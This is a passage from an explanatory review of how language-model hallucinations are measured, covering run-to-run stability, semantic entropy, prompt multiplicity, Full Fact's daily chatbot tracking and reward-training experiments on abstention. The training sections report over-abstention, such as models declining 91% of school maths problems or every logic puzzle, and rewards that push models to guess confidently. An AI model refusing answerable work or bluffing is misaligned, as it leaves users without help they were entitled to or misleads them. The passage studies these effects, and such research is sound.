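| Right in both of 2 runs | 70% | 49% |
| Right in all of 5 runs | 70% | 17% |
| Right in all of 10 runs | 70% | 3% |
| Pairwise agreement | 100% | 49% to 58% |
| Accuracy of the most common answer in 5 runs | 70% | at least 84% |

The variable model's chance of being right *k* times in a row is 0.7 to the power *k*, which falls quickly as *k* grows. Its pairwise agreement is 49% (0.7 × 0.7) if it never repeats a wrong answer. If it always makes the same mistake on a given question, two wrong runs also agree, which adds 9 percentage points (0.3 × 0.3) for a total of 58%.

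Someone who asks once faces the same 30% risk with either model. With five runs, a user is better off with the variable model, because its most common answer is usually right, whereas rerunning the fixed model adds expense without changing the answer. But a company that must tell every customer the same thing about refunds might prefer the fixed model, since it could find the 30 bad answers once and write corrections for them.

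All-*k* accuracy also magnifies grading mistakes. If a grader randomly marks 3% of correct answers as wrong, a model that is right every time would score only 74% on all-10 accuracy.

### What a steady total can hide

A benchmark score can stay stable even when individual answers change, because changes across thousands of questions mostly cancel out. Jackson and colleagues ran AA-Omniscience ten times on each model in a sample, and the standard deviation of every model's net score was below 0.005.

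They don't specify the scale, but it is very unlikely to be the published one, which runs from −100 to 100. On that scale, changing one answer from an abstention to a correct one moves the score by 0.017, so a standard deviation of 0.005 would mean that the total almost never changed. On a scale from −1 to 1, a standard deviation of 0.005 is plausible and equals half a point on the published scale.

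Many answers can change between runs even if the score varies by only half a point. Suppose a model has an independent 50% chance of getting each of 900 questions right, gets them wrong otherwise, and always gives the same answers to the other 5,100. Each of the 900 scores +1 or −1, with a variance of 1, so their sum has a standard deviation of √900 = 30. Dividing by all 6,000 questions gives 0.005, or half a point. A model could therefore answer almost 15% of the test this randomly and still pass the check. If it were equally likely to abstain or give a wrong answer, the limit would be almost 3,600 questions. A model that invents a different date each time it is asked the same question scores −1 every time, so those changes don't affect its score at all.

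Jackson and colleagues wanted to know whether one run is enough to score a model, and their check works for that purpose. It doesn't show whether a lawyer who has received one answer would get a matching answer on a second attempt.

Smaller tests have the same gap. In *AusClinBench*, Epstein (2026) tested 28 models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules and warned that the confidence intervals leave out run-to-run variation. The top scorer, GPT-6 Astra Pro, missed 10 of its 137 scored questions, but one run can't show whether it would miss the same 10 again.

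### Semantic entropy

Repeated sampling can also show a user that a particular answer may be unreliable. The two-sample check in the SimpleQA experiment does this crudely, by abstaining when two answers disagree. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes semantic entropy, which uses more samples and measures how far the answers disagree on a question such as where an obscure painter was born.

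1. The software samples ten answers to the same prompt, with the randomness on.
2. A language model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Porto" and "She was born in Porto" form one group. "Portugal" goes in a separate group, because being born in Portugal doesn't imply being born in Porto.
3. The software computes the entropy of the groups, where *p* is each group's share of the answers:

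semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

If five of ten answers name Porto, three name Lisbon and two name Braga, the entropy is 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 1.03. The table compares this with other possible results.

| Ten answers, grouped by meaning | Semantic entropy | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All name Porto | 0 | 100% |
| 9 Porto, 1 Lisbon | 0.33 | 80% |
| 5 Porto, 3 Lisbon, 2 Braga | 1.03 | 31% |
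| Ten different places | 2.30 | 0% |

The grouping matters because a model can phrase one answer in many ways. Without it, ten differently worded sentences that all name Porto would have an entropy of 2.30 instead of 0. This version counts answers, while another version from Farquhar and colleagues weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it, which requires access to those probabilities.

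The developer then chooses a cut-off above which the system abstains or shows a warning. A cut-off of 0.5 would flag the third and fourth rows. But if the painter was born in Coimbra and the model names Porto all ten times, the entropy is zero, as it would be for ten correct answers. Lowering the cut-off or taking more samples doesn't help if the model keeps naming Porto. The method can also raise false alarms, since a request to name any Portuguese city could produce ten different answers that are all correct.

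Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge the first limitation. They aim to detect arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations, and don't claim to catch errors that a model makes consistently because it learned something false. Kim and colleagues use the same word differently, for an error that no rewording corrects. Their definition includes mistakes the model repeats every time, which semantic entropy can't detect.

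Later work has made the method faster and more fine-grained. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) trains a small classifier to estimate semantic entropy from the model's internal activations, so the system doesn't have to sample ten answers. *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the all-or-nothing groups with degrees of similarity, so that "Porto" can count as closer to "a suburb of Porto" than to "Lisbon". Both still estimate how much a model's answers vary, so they would probably miss the Coimbra error too. To catch it, a system needs outside information, such as a document or a second model that hasn't learned the same mistake.

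### Same accuracy, different answers

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, examine what happens when the prompt changes and sampling plays no part. Their term "prompt multiplicity" refers to prompts that give a model about the same overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions. Formally, a benchmark has prompt multiplicity if at least one question gets different answers under two of the prompts. To measure how much it has, they use a quantity called ambiguity:

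ambiguity = questions whose answer differs between at least two prompts / all questions

They tested 16 open models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. For Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, they shuffled the order of the answer options. For TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, they shuffled the worked examples that come before each question. Wiki-FACTOR, built from Wikipedia, had nothing to shuffle, so they used a program to paraphrase the text. In every case, the software calculated the probability the model assigned to each option, adjusted for length, and took the most probable option as the model's answer.

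The table gives results for four of the models. The figure after ± is the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts.

| Model | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ambiguity | Med-HALT accuracy | Med-HALT ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 39.3% ± 0.8 | 17.1% | 34.6% ± 0.2 | 31.0% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33.0% ± 1.0 | 21.8% | 34.8% ± 0.4 | 60.5% |
| Bloom 7.1B | 23.2% ± 1.3 | 18.4% | 28.5% ± 0.6 | 56.4% |
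| OPT 30B | 22.6% ± 0.9 | 23.4% | 28.3% ± 0.4 | 50.0% |

The two Llama models are a real but less extreme example of the fixed and variable models above. They had almost the same accuracy on Med-HALT, but Llama 2 changed its answer on about twice as many questions as Llama 3. Earlier researchers had checked only whether rephrasing changed overall accuracy on such benchmarks, and found that it hardly did.

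Ambiguity is a strict measure, because one odd answer among fifty prompts counts as much as an even split. Adding prompts can raise ambiguity but never lower it, so figures from different numbers of prompts aren't comparable. The gap between TruthfulQA and Med-HALT may come partly from the difference in method, since shuffling the options could change a model's answers more than shuffling the examples. This difference doesn't affect the comparison between the two Llama models.

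### Consistent and inconsistent errors

For each question, Ganesh and colleagues then calculate how often pairs of prompts produce the same answer. They call this self-consistency and set a threshold of 0.8, which means that at least nine of ten prompts must produce the same answer. Questions that reach the threshold are either consistently correct or consistently wrong, and the rest count as randomness. A question can therefore count as random even if the benchmark's standard prompt produces the right answer.

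Models appear to know less when only consistently correct answers count. On TruthfulQA and Med-HALT, Ganesh and colleagues found typical accuracy of 25% to 30%, but only 15% to 20% of answers were consistently correct. So perhaps ten points of accuracy came from questions whose answers depended on the prompt. Most errors on TruthfulQA were consistent, as one would expect of a test about widespread myths. Errors on Med-HALT were far more random, which suggests that the models were guessing. Wiki-FACTOR had many errors of both kinds.

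One Med-HALT question describes a woman, 28 weeks pregnant, with a fever and joint pain, whose doctors are testing her for Lyme disease. Under the standard prompt, Llama 3 8B and its Instruct version made the same mistake. When the experimenters shuffled the options, Llama 3 8B changed its answer, while the Instruct version always chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. A doctor who asked Llama 3 8B twice might notice the disagreement and look up the treatment, but asking the Instruct version again would only make the wrong drug seem more certain. However, someone who wanted a particular answer could keep rewording the question to Llama 3 8B until it gave that answer.

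These effects may be larger or smaller in current chatbots. None of the 16 models has more than 30 billion parameters, and the newest, Llama 3, dates from 2024. The multiple-choice format also forced the models to pick an answer, so the "random" questions may include many that a chatbot would have declined. Ganesh and colleagues used this format because free-text answers need a grader, which could itself be unstable. They also didn't check whether the automatic paraphrases kept the original meaning.

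### What hallucination detectors detect

Ganesh and colleagues used the same data to test four simple hallucination detectors, all of which rely on the model's uncertainty. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its answer, and entropy measures how widely the model spread its probabilities. Surprisal uses numerical representations of the text, and SelfCheck adapts a method that compares an answer with the model's other answers.

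For each of the 16 models, they averaged a detector's scores over right answers and over wrong ones, then tested whether the two averages differed systematically across models. They did the same for consistent and inconsistent answers. In each cell below, the first p-value is for right versus wrong answers and the second is for consistent versus inconsistent ones. A small p-value means chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large.

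| Detector | TruthfulQA | Wiki-FACTOR | Med-HALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.899; <0.001 | 0.039; <0.001 | <0.001; <0.001 |
| Entropy | 0.063; <0.001 | <0.001; <0.001 | 0.404; <0.001 |
| Surprisal | 0.782; 0.025 | 0.231; 0.003 | 0.003; 0.008 |
| SelfCheck | 0.065; <0.001 | 0.001; 0.058 | 0.003; <0.001 |

Ganesh and colleagues' conclusion that these methods detect consistency, not correctness, is a little too strong. At the usual p-value cut-off of 0.05, the detectors separated consistent from inconsistent answers in 11 of 12 cases, but they also separated right from wrong answers in 6 of 12. On Wiki-FACTOR, SelfCheck even did better on correctness than on consistency. The p-values also measure only the strength of the evidence for a difference, not the size of the difference or how many errors a detector would catch.

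The differences between benchmarks are stronger evidence than the total. None of the four detectors separated right answers from wrong ones on TruthfulQA, where most errors are consistent, but three did on Med-HALT, where many are random. This would be expected if detectors catch errors only when the model's answers vary. Semantic entropy wasn't among the four, but it should have the same weakness because it also relies on variation between answers.

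Giving a model documents supplies the outside information that these detectors lack. Ganesh and colleagues added a search program that retrieved Wikipedia passages for Wiki-FACTOR and for FEVER, another benchmark built from Wikipedia. More answers became consistently correct, but many that had been consistently wrong became random. The search seems to be the cause, since paraphrasing a question changed the retrieved documents most often for the questions with random answers. The program matched words rather than meanings, so a better one might vary less.

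### Twenty-two questions, every day for ten weeks

Many chatbots now search the web, and the pages they find change as well as the wording of the questions. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has started to track the answers over time. According to Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, chatbots had made dozens of major errors in an earlier trial that asked them to assess false claims. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support, and staff labelled the answers by hand on five criteria:

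| Criterion | What the staff looked for |
|---|---|
| Factuality | Accurate claims that represent the evidence correctly |
| Transparency | Good sources, acknowledged limits, and facts kept apart from opinion |
| Timeliness | Current information, or a warning that it may be out of date |
| Consistency | Materially the same answer over time and under different wordings |
| Civic responsibility | Balance on democratic questions, without amplifying misinformation |

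The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the core misinformation around the more sensitive ones. Their weaknesses included giving outdated figures and presenting rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in only "a handful of cases". In one of them, a model abandoned a coherent answer.

TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study, names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok and gives examples. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The women's team won the European title in both years, so the 2022 answer was out of date rather than invented.

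Another question was how many migrants had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026. Most answers were right, but on 4 August Gemini gave 12,210. It had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to 1 August, 14,526, so its figure wrongly included the arrivals on 1 August. A mistake like this may depend on which page a search finds that day, since a page with the half-year total would have made the subtraction unnecessary.

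Other errors show why evaluators should check consistency against the correct answer. Several chatbots gave a weekly asylum support rate of £8.86, though a rate of £9.95 had replaced it in June 2025. A chatbot that gave the old rate every day would be consistent but wrong. A chatbot that named Keir Starmer as prime minister in June and Andy Burnham in August would have been right to change its answer, because Burnham took over in July. DeepSeek still named Starmer on 15 September. An evaluator should therefore count a changed answer as a failure only if the correct answer stayed the same, and should also count it as an error when a chatbot keeps an outdated answer.

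### What so few questions can show

Ten weeks of daily runs give about 70 answers per chatbot to each question, which is enough to catch rare mistakes. If a chatbot randomly gets a question wrong one day in twenty, a single test has a 5% chance of catching the error, while 70 daily tests have a 97% chance of catching it at least once. Even 70 correct answers in a row are compatible with a failure rate of about 4%.

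The repeats don't make up for the small number of questions. If a chatbot were consistent on 20 of the 22, its rate would be 91%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 72% to 97%. That interval also assumes the questions were randomly selected from everything people ask, whereas Full Fact chose subjects of public interest in the UK. The study can show that a particular chatbot gave conflicting answers about asylum support, but it isn't enough to rank chatbots by consistency in general or to estimate how often they contradict themselves on medicine or software.

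Asking a question once a day also doesn't show why the answer changed. If a chatbot is wrong on Sunday and right on Monday, the company may have updated the model, the search may have found a better page, or random sampling may have produced a different answer. Asking each question several times on the same day would help distinguish these causes. An update would be an unlikely explanation if the answers already disagreed within an hour. Sampling would be unlikely if the answers all agreed on Sunday and all changed on Monday.

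## Training experiments: what happens when one measure is optimised

Most results so far describe finished models, which differ in too many ways to show why one guesses and another abstains. A cleaner test is to train copies of the same model with different rewards and compare them. The experiments below use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers training questions, a program scores each response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

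### Rewarding only correct answers

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition maths problems. A correct answer earned 1 point and anything else earned 0. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, but that reply also earned 0.

They then gave the models questions that have no answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the problems in UMWP, a set of unanswerable maths questions, before training and 8% afterwards. Refusals fell for every model on all three unanswerable sets, and in 8 of the 12 cases the final rate was 1% or lower. This supports Kirichenko and colleagues' suspicion that rewarding only solutions makes reasoning models worse at abstaining.

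In one problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, starting at 1, and erases one. The solver must find the erased number from the average of the rest. Without the starting point, several answers are possible, but the trained model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

### Adding unanswerable problems

Shi and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini make some of the training problems unanswerable, mostly by removing a condition or making it vague. An answer to one of these earned the point only if it was "I don't know". The table compares training without unanswerable problems to training in which they made up 10% of the problems. The accuracy figures are averages over five maths tests, calculated from the published results.

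| Model | Unanswerable maths declined | Unanswerable factual questions declined | Accuracy on answerable maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 53% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 53% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 34% → 32% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 49% → 47% |

The maths results show that the three larger models can tell the two kinds of problem apart. If they had simply become more likely to decline, they would have lost far more than 2 to 4 points of accuracy. The largest loss on any one test was 10 points, on a contest with only 40 problems. Shi and colleagues don't report how often the models declined answerable problems, so the lost accuracy may include both over-abstention and new errors.

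The factual results are less convincing. The factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, come from a set called SelfAware and are all unanswerable. The experiment includes no answerable ones as a control, so a model that had learned to decline anything outside maths would score 100%.

The share of unanswerable questions in the training data also matters. A 1% share had almost no effect, and the smallest model needed 30% before it declined most unanswerable questions. At 50%, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B fell from about 55% to 45%, and Llama's from 36% to 25%. Poor rewrites may have contributed to these drops. o3-mini rewrote questions to make them unanswerable, but only 87% of the rewrites in a sample checked by two of the researchers met their criteria. If some of the rest were still solvable, the training rewarded the model for declining solvable questions.

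This reward also covers only one kind of abstention. On a solvable problem that is too hard for the model, "I don't know" still earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, so the reward favours guessing.

### How a penalty changes the lesson

A three-way reward closes that gap by applying the SimpleQA section's scoring rule during training: 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −*L* for a wrong answer.

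The software samples several responses to the same question and compares each response's reward with the group's average. Training then makes responses above the average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose a model answers a question four times, giving two correct answers, one "I don't know" and one wrong answer.

| Penalty *L* | Average reward | "I don't know", relative to average | Wrong answer, relative to average |
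|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −1.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −2.00 |
| 5 | −0.75 | +0.75 | −4.25 |

At a penalty of *L* = 0, training discourages the abstention exactly as much as the error. At *L* = 1, it discourages the abstention much less. At *L* = 5, it encourages the model to abstain, even though two of its three attempts were right. The switch from discouraging to encouraging abstention comes at *L* = 2, because the confidence threshold there is 67%, the same as the share of attempts that were right. Raising the penalty therefore raises the accuracy below which the model learns to decline a question.

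If all of a model's attempts at a question are wrong, a reward for correctness alone gives every response 0, so the model learns nothing from the question. With any penalty for wrong answers, "I don't know" scores higher than a wrong answer.

### Two rewards, one model

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of reward in *TruthRL*. (A different Wei led the SimpleQA paper.) They trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and used another language model as the grader. In the two-way version, a correct answer earned 1 and everything else earned −1. The three-way version used *L* = 1. The table shows the results on CRAG. The abstention rates and the last column are calculated from the published figures.

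| Version | Accuracy | Error rate | Abstention | Accuracy on attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From memory, before training | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% | 47% |
| From memory, two-way reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% | 43% |
| From memory, three-way reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% | 70% |
| With documents, before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 53% |
| With documents, two-way reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 60% |
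| With documents, three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |

The two-way reward produced the most accurate model in both settings and almost eliminated abstention. When the model answered from memory, its accuracy rose by less than 3 points, while its error rate rose by nearly 13 points.

Changing the reward from two-way to three-way lowered accuracy from memory by 4 points and the error rate by 41 points. If the two models otherwise answered alike, the model trained with the three-way reward mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. On that assumption, it would have answered only about 9% of the declined questions correctly, compared with 43% of all questions.

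Wei and colleagues' comparison with R-Tuning gives even clearer evidence, because both versions of the model attempted about the same share of questions. R-Tuning is an older method that trains a model to reply "I don't know" to every question it failed in all of 256 attempts. On CRAG from memory, a Qwen model trained this way attempted 36% of the questions and got 14.5% of the test right. With the three-way reward, the same model attempted 34% and got 24.9% of the test right, a difference that caution can't explain.

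With R-Tuning, over-abstention also spread to GSM8K, a school maths test, where the Llama version declined 91% of the problems and got 2% right. The version trained with the three-way reward declined 3% and got 85% right, slightly more than before training.

The reward for abstaining is a second control. The next table again uses Llama with documents, and the penalty for a wrong answer stays at 1 point.

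| Reward for abstaining | Threshold *t* | Accuracy | Error rate | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 gives the best balance, but they judge balance by the net score, which uses the same penalty as that reward. At *L* = 3, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 would score about 3, and the model trained with a reward of 0 would score about −2.

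Training also magnifies a grader's mistakes. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language-model grader with a simple rule for recognising correct answers, the trained model got only 3.6% of the questions wrong. That error rate would look excellent on its own, but the model got essentially none right and declined the rest. The rule presumably rejected correct answers in unexpected wording, so answering seemed to lose points even when the answer was right.

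### Raising the penalty

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) varied the penalty much more widely. They trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B on hard problems from the MATH dataset and tested each copy 16 times on 2,538 other problems.

| Training penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | Accuracy | Error rate | Abstention | Accuracy on attempted problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% |
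| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

Going from *L* = 0 to *L* = 1 reduced error by 5.2 points and accuracy by less than 1 point. Fewer badly formatted answers, which count as wrong, accounted for 1.4 of those 5.2 points. Going from *L* = 5 to *L* = 10 reduced error by another 2.5 points but lowered accuracy by 19 points.

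Whether the last step is worthwhile depends on the actual penalty for an error. If it is 10 points, the *L* = 10 model scores 35 and the *L* = 5 model scores 30. If it is 1 point, the *L* = 10 model scores 60, compared with 81 for the *L* = 1 model.

A penalty can also be so high that a model learns only to decline. On logic puzzles, a smaller Qwen model trained at *L* = 20 ended up declining everything. At *L* = 10, it declined 97% of the easy puzzles about a quarter of the way through training. By the end, it declined only about 10% of the easy puzzles but still over 95% of the hard ones. A developer who had stopped training early would have released a model that declined nearly every puzzle, and might have blamed the reward.

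### Better judgement or more caution?

A model can make fewer errors because it has become better at distinguishing questions it would answer correctly from those it would get wrong, or because it declines to answer more often. On a curve of error against coverage, the first change lowers the curve, while the second only moves the model along it.

Mohamadi and colleagues tested this by looking at how the *L* = 0 model, which hardly ever abstains, did on the problems that each of the other models declined. They did the same for a smaller model trained on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. We can calculate from their figures how many of the *L* = 0 model's wrong and right answers were to questions that the more cautious model declined.

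| Training penalty *L* | Maths: wrong answers avoided | Maths: right answers lost | Medicine: wrong answers avoided | Medicine: right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 2% | 60% | 36% |
| 2 | 40% | 4% | 93% | 72% |
| 5 | 49% | 8% | 99% | 90% |
| 10 | 74% | 29% | nearly all | nearly all |

A model that abstained at random would avoid wrong answers and lose right ones at the same rate. In maths, the *L* = 1 model avoided wrong answers at about 15 times the rate it lost right ones, so its abstentions were well targeted. In medicine, the two rates were much closer. At *L* = 5, the medical model was right on 87% of the questions it attempted, so it had some ability to pick out questions it could answer. But it attempted only 7% of all questions, and its overall accuracy fell from 50% to about 6%.

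Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that both subjects are worth testing because the maths problems depend on reasoning and the medical questions on knowledge. A model can detect a contradiction in its own working, but a missing fact about a drug may leave no such sign. The medical model was also less than half the size of the maths model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the subject.

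Down the maths columns, the change looks mostly like a rising threshold for answering. The *L* = 5 model had already declined the easily recognised failures. The *L* = 10 model declined 557 more problems, but only about 13% of those would have been errors, hardly more than the 11% in the test as a whole.

Mohamadi and colleagues argue that training models at different penalties does more than change the threshold at which a single model answers. They trained another copy to state its confidence accurately and let it answer only when that confidence was above the threshold for each penalty. At *L* = 10, this confidence-trained copy got 42.7% right and 2.6% wrong, while the model trained at that penalty got 62.9% right and 2.8% wrong. The penalty-trained model was 20 points more accurate at almost the same error rate, so it separated right from wrong answers better than the stated confidence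 did. However, the confidence-trained copy gave almost identical results at thresholds of 67% and 83%, so its confidence figures must have been bunched together, and a slightly different threshold might have narrowed the gap.

The models also worked well in sequence. The experimenters asked the *L* = 10 model first and, whenever a model declined, passed the problem to the one trained at the next lower penalty. Stopping at *L* = 1 gave 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, averaging 1.5 attempts per problem. This matched the accuracy of the *L* = 0 model with 4.6 points less error. Changing a model's caution alone could not achieve that. Adding the *L* = 0 model at the end raised accuracy by 1.4 points but also raised error by 3.1 points.

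The explanations that models gave for abstaining are a poor guide to whether abstaining was the right choice. In 44 abstentions on logic puzzles, 59% of the explanations referred to time or effort, such as the problem taking too long, and only 23% referred to difficulty. The wording was similar whether the model avoided an error by abstaining or gave up on a problem that a less cautious copy often solved.

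### Changing only the prompt

Mohamadi and colleagues found that stating a penalty in the prompt, which takes much less compute than training with one, had very little effect. Before any penalty training, the medical model declined 6.6% of the questions when the prompt said a wrong answer would lose 1 point, and 5.9% when it said 5 points. The copies trained with those penalties declined 46% and 93%, respectively.

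They also tried to train a single maths model to follow whatever penalty the prompt stated. Its abstention rate rose with the penalty, but only by 8 percentage points across the whole range, compared with a 34-point difference between the separately trained models. The single model behaved much like one trained at the average penalty. This is a problem for open rubrics, which work best if one model can adjust to different rules.

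Zong and colleagues' *I-CALM* prompt combines a confidence figure, payoffs and principles. The stated payoffs are 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", so answering has the higher expected score only when the chance of being right is above 70%. The table adds two models to the GPT-5 mini result given earlier. Its last column shows the results of a simpler method, keeping only the most confident answers, at the same coverage.

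| Model | Error among answers, plain question | Coverage, I-CALM | Error among answers, I-CALM | Error among answers, confidence cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 53.3% | 56.4% | 35.5% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.4% | 70.6% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.3% | 44.7% | 51.5% | 57.1% |

The abstentions were far from random. Measured over all questions, GPT-5 mini's accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points, while its error rate fell by about 32. Gemini's accuracy fell by about 8 points and its error rate by about 22.

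Only Llama shows a clear gain in judgement over the simpler confidence cut-off. Gemini's difference is within the margin of error, and GPT-5 mini did worse. Zong and colleagues report an average improvement of 28.7% over the cut-off, using a measure they call abstention informedness:

abstention informedness = share of would-be errors declined − share of would-be correct answers declined

The forced guesses described earlier supply the answers that the model withheld. The 28.7% is the average of −8% for GPT-5 mini, +16% for Gemini and +78% for Llama. Most of it comes from Llama, an 8-billion-parameter model released in 2024.

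They then removed one part of the prompt at a time for GPT-5 mini.

| Prompt | Coverage | Error among answers | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 56% | 36% | 0.44 |
| Without payoffs | 76% | 43% | 0.33 |
| Without principles | 68% | 42% | 0.38 |
| Without confidence | 25% | 26% | 0.30 |

Zong and colleagues infer that every part of the prompt helps the model abstain on the questions it would otherwise get wrong. The payoffs and principles clearly made it more cautious, but the table doesn't establish that they improved its judgement, because informedness also changes when a model moves along a single curve by becoming more or less cautious. In the maths experiment above, informedness rose from 0.32 to 0.45 as the training penalty rose from 1 to 10. Zong and colleagues also plotted every version of the prompt they tried on GPT-5 mini, and the results lay close to one curve, as they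 would if the prompts mainly changed how cautious the model was.

The models also didn't use the payoffs to calculate when to answer. In a test of extreme values, GPT-5 mini declined 48% of the questions it would otherwise have got wrong under the standard payoffs, and 47% when a wrong answer lost 100 points, although that penalty justifies answering only at more than 99% confidence. When the reward for "I don't know" was raised from 0.4 to 40, the model declined 78% of such questions. But under that rule abstaining always scores more than answering, even with complete certainty, and the model still gave 68% of the correct answers it could have given. It seems to have treated the large reward as general encouragement to abstain.

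### Measures missing from these experiments

None of these four papers reports grounding, acceptance of false premises or stability before and after changing the reward or prompt. A developer who adopted one of the methods would therefore not know whether the model had improved or worsened in those respects.

Some experiments come close to testing grounding or false premises. Wei and colleagues gave their models retrieved documents, but the grader checked only whether the answer was correct, so a model could ignore the documents, answer from memory and earn full marks. They also tested "hallucination-baiting" questions, but these offer a choice between two named options and don't contain a false assumption. Some of the unanswerable problems that Shi and colleagues used contain impossible conditions. Because "I don't know" earns the full reward on these problems, the model has no incentive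 to tell the user what is wrong. Experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that this gap matters, since training a model to correct false premises made it reject true ones too.

The closest result to a test of stability concerns abstentions. Mohamadi and colleagues took the logic-puzzle model trained at *L* = 1 and repeated each question it declined, for up to 64 attempts in total. Abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, accuracy rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, and the error rate rose from about 3% to 7%. For most of the puzzles the model had first declined, retrying produced an answer, and that answer was usually right. If a chatbot behaved the same way, a user could undo much of the caution added by training by repeatedly pressing "retry".

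## Test suites that combine several measures

The training experiments each tracked only a few measures. A test suite runs several tests on the same models, so it can show how a gain on one measure affected the others. Which model ranks first can depend on which failures the suite's designers include and whether they add the results into one score.

### What each suite measures

Bang and colleagues built HalluLens around their definition of hallucination as a conflict with either the training data or the input. They wrote three new tests for conflicts with the training data. The first has 5,000 short questions about Wikipedia pages, the second has 250 prompts that need longer answers, and the third has questions about things that don't exist, such as an animal called *Penapis lusitanica*. A program writes fresh questions for these tests at each evaluation, so developers can't train on them.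 For conflicts with the input, they used three existing tests, including Vectara's summarisation leaderboard. HalluLens has no total score.

The test of longer answers also corrects a weakness of FActScore, which can reward a model for stating only two safe facts. It combines two figures, precision and recall:

precision = claims that Wikipedia supports / all claims in the answer

recall = claims that Wikipedia supports / 32 (at most 100%)

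An answer with two true claims has a precision of 100% but a recall of 6%, and their harmonic mean is 12%.

*PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures by cause. Its 9,448 questions fall into four parts, each meant to isolate one cause. "Knowledge errors" covers false or outdated information the model has learned. "Missing knowledge" covers specialist subjects as well as invented, private and very recent facts, which a model presumably shouldn't claim to know. The reasoning questions supply the facts needed to answer them, and the last part tests whether a model follows instructions about format, length and language. The overall H-Score is the unweighted average of the four error rates.

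FACTS Grounding is one of four parts of a test suite by Cheng and colleagues. The second part has 2,104 questions to answer from memory, the third has 1,884 to answer with a search tool, and the fourth has about 1,500 on images. The FACTS Score is the average accuracy on the four parts.

The University of Hong Kong Business School's ranking has "factual" and "faithful" questions. The factual group includes questions with false premises, such as one in which the user complains about using an iPhone in 2000 and asks for other recommendations. The faithful group tests whether a model stays within a supplied passage and whether it follows instructions, such as using the word "trees" exactly three times in a short essay. The school's English page gives an example of a failing answer that does contain "trees" three times, perhaps because translation changed the count.

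| Property | HalluLens | PRISM | FACTS suite | Hong Kong ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Short and long answers | Knowledge errors | From memory, with search and about images | Yes |
| Correct abstention | Invented names, plus a count of needless refusals | Invented, private and recent facts | Reported for two parts but left out of the total | No separate question type |
| False-premise resistance | Only through invented names presented as real | No separate part | No | Yes |
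| Grounding | Three existing tests | Partly, through summaries in the reasoning part | Yes | Yes |
| Stability | No | Not directly, though some questions target facts that models remember inconsistently | No | No |

No suite measures whether a model gives the same answer twice, which was one of Full Fact's five criteria. Bang and colleagues checked that a model's scores on the short questions barely change when a program writes a new set of questions, but individual answers can change while the total score stays steady.

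PRISM and the Hong Kong ranking also count failures that aren't hallucinations in the sense used here. For example, an essay that uses the word "trees" four times breaks an instruction about word use without stating anything false.

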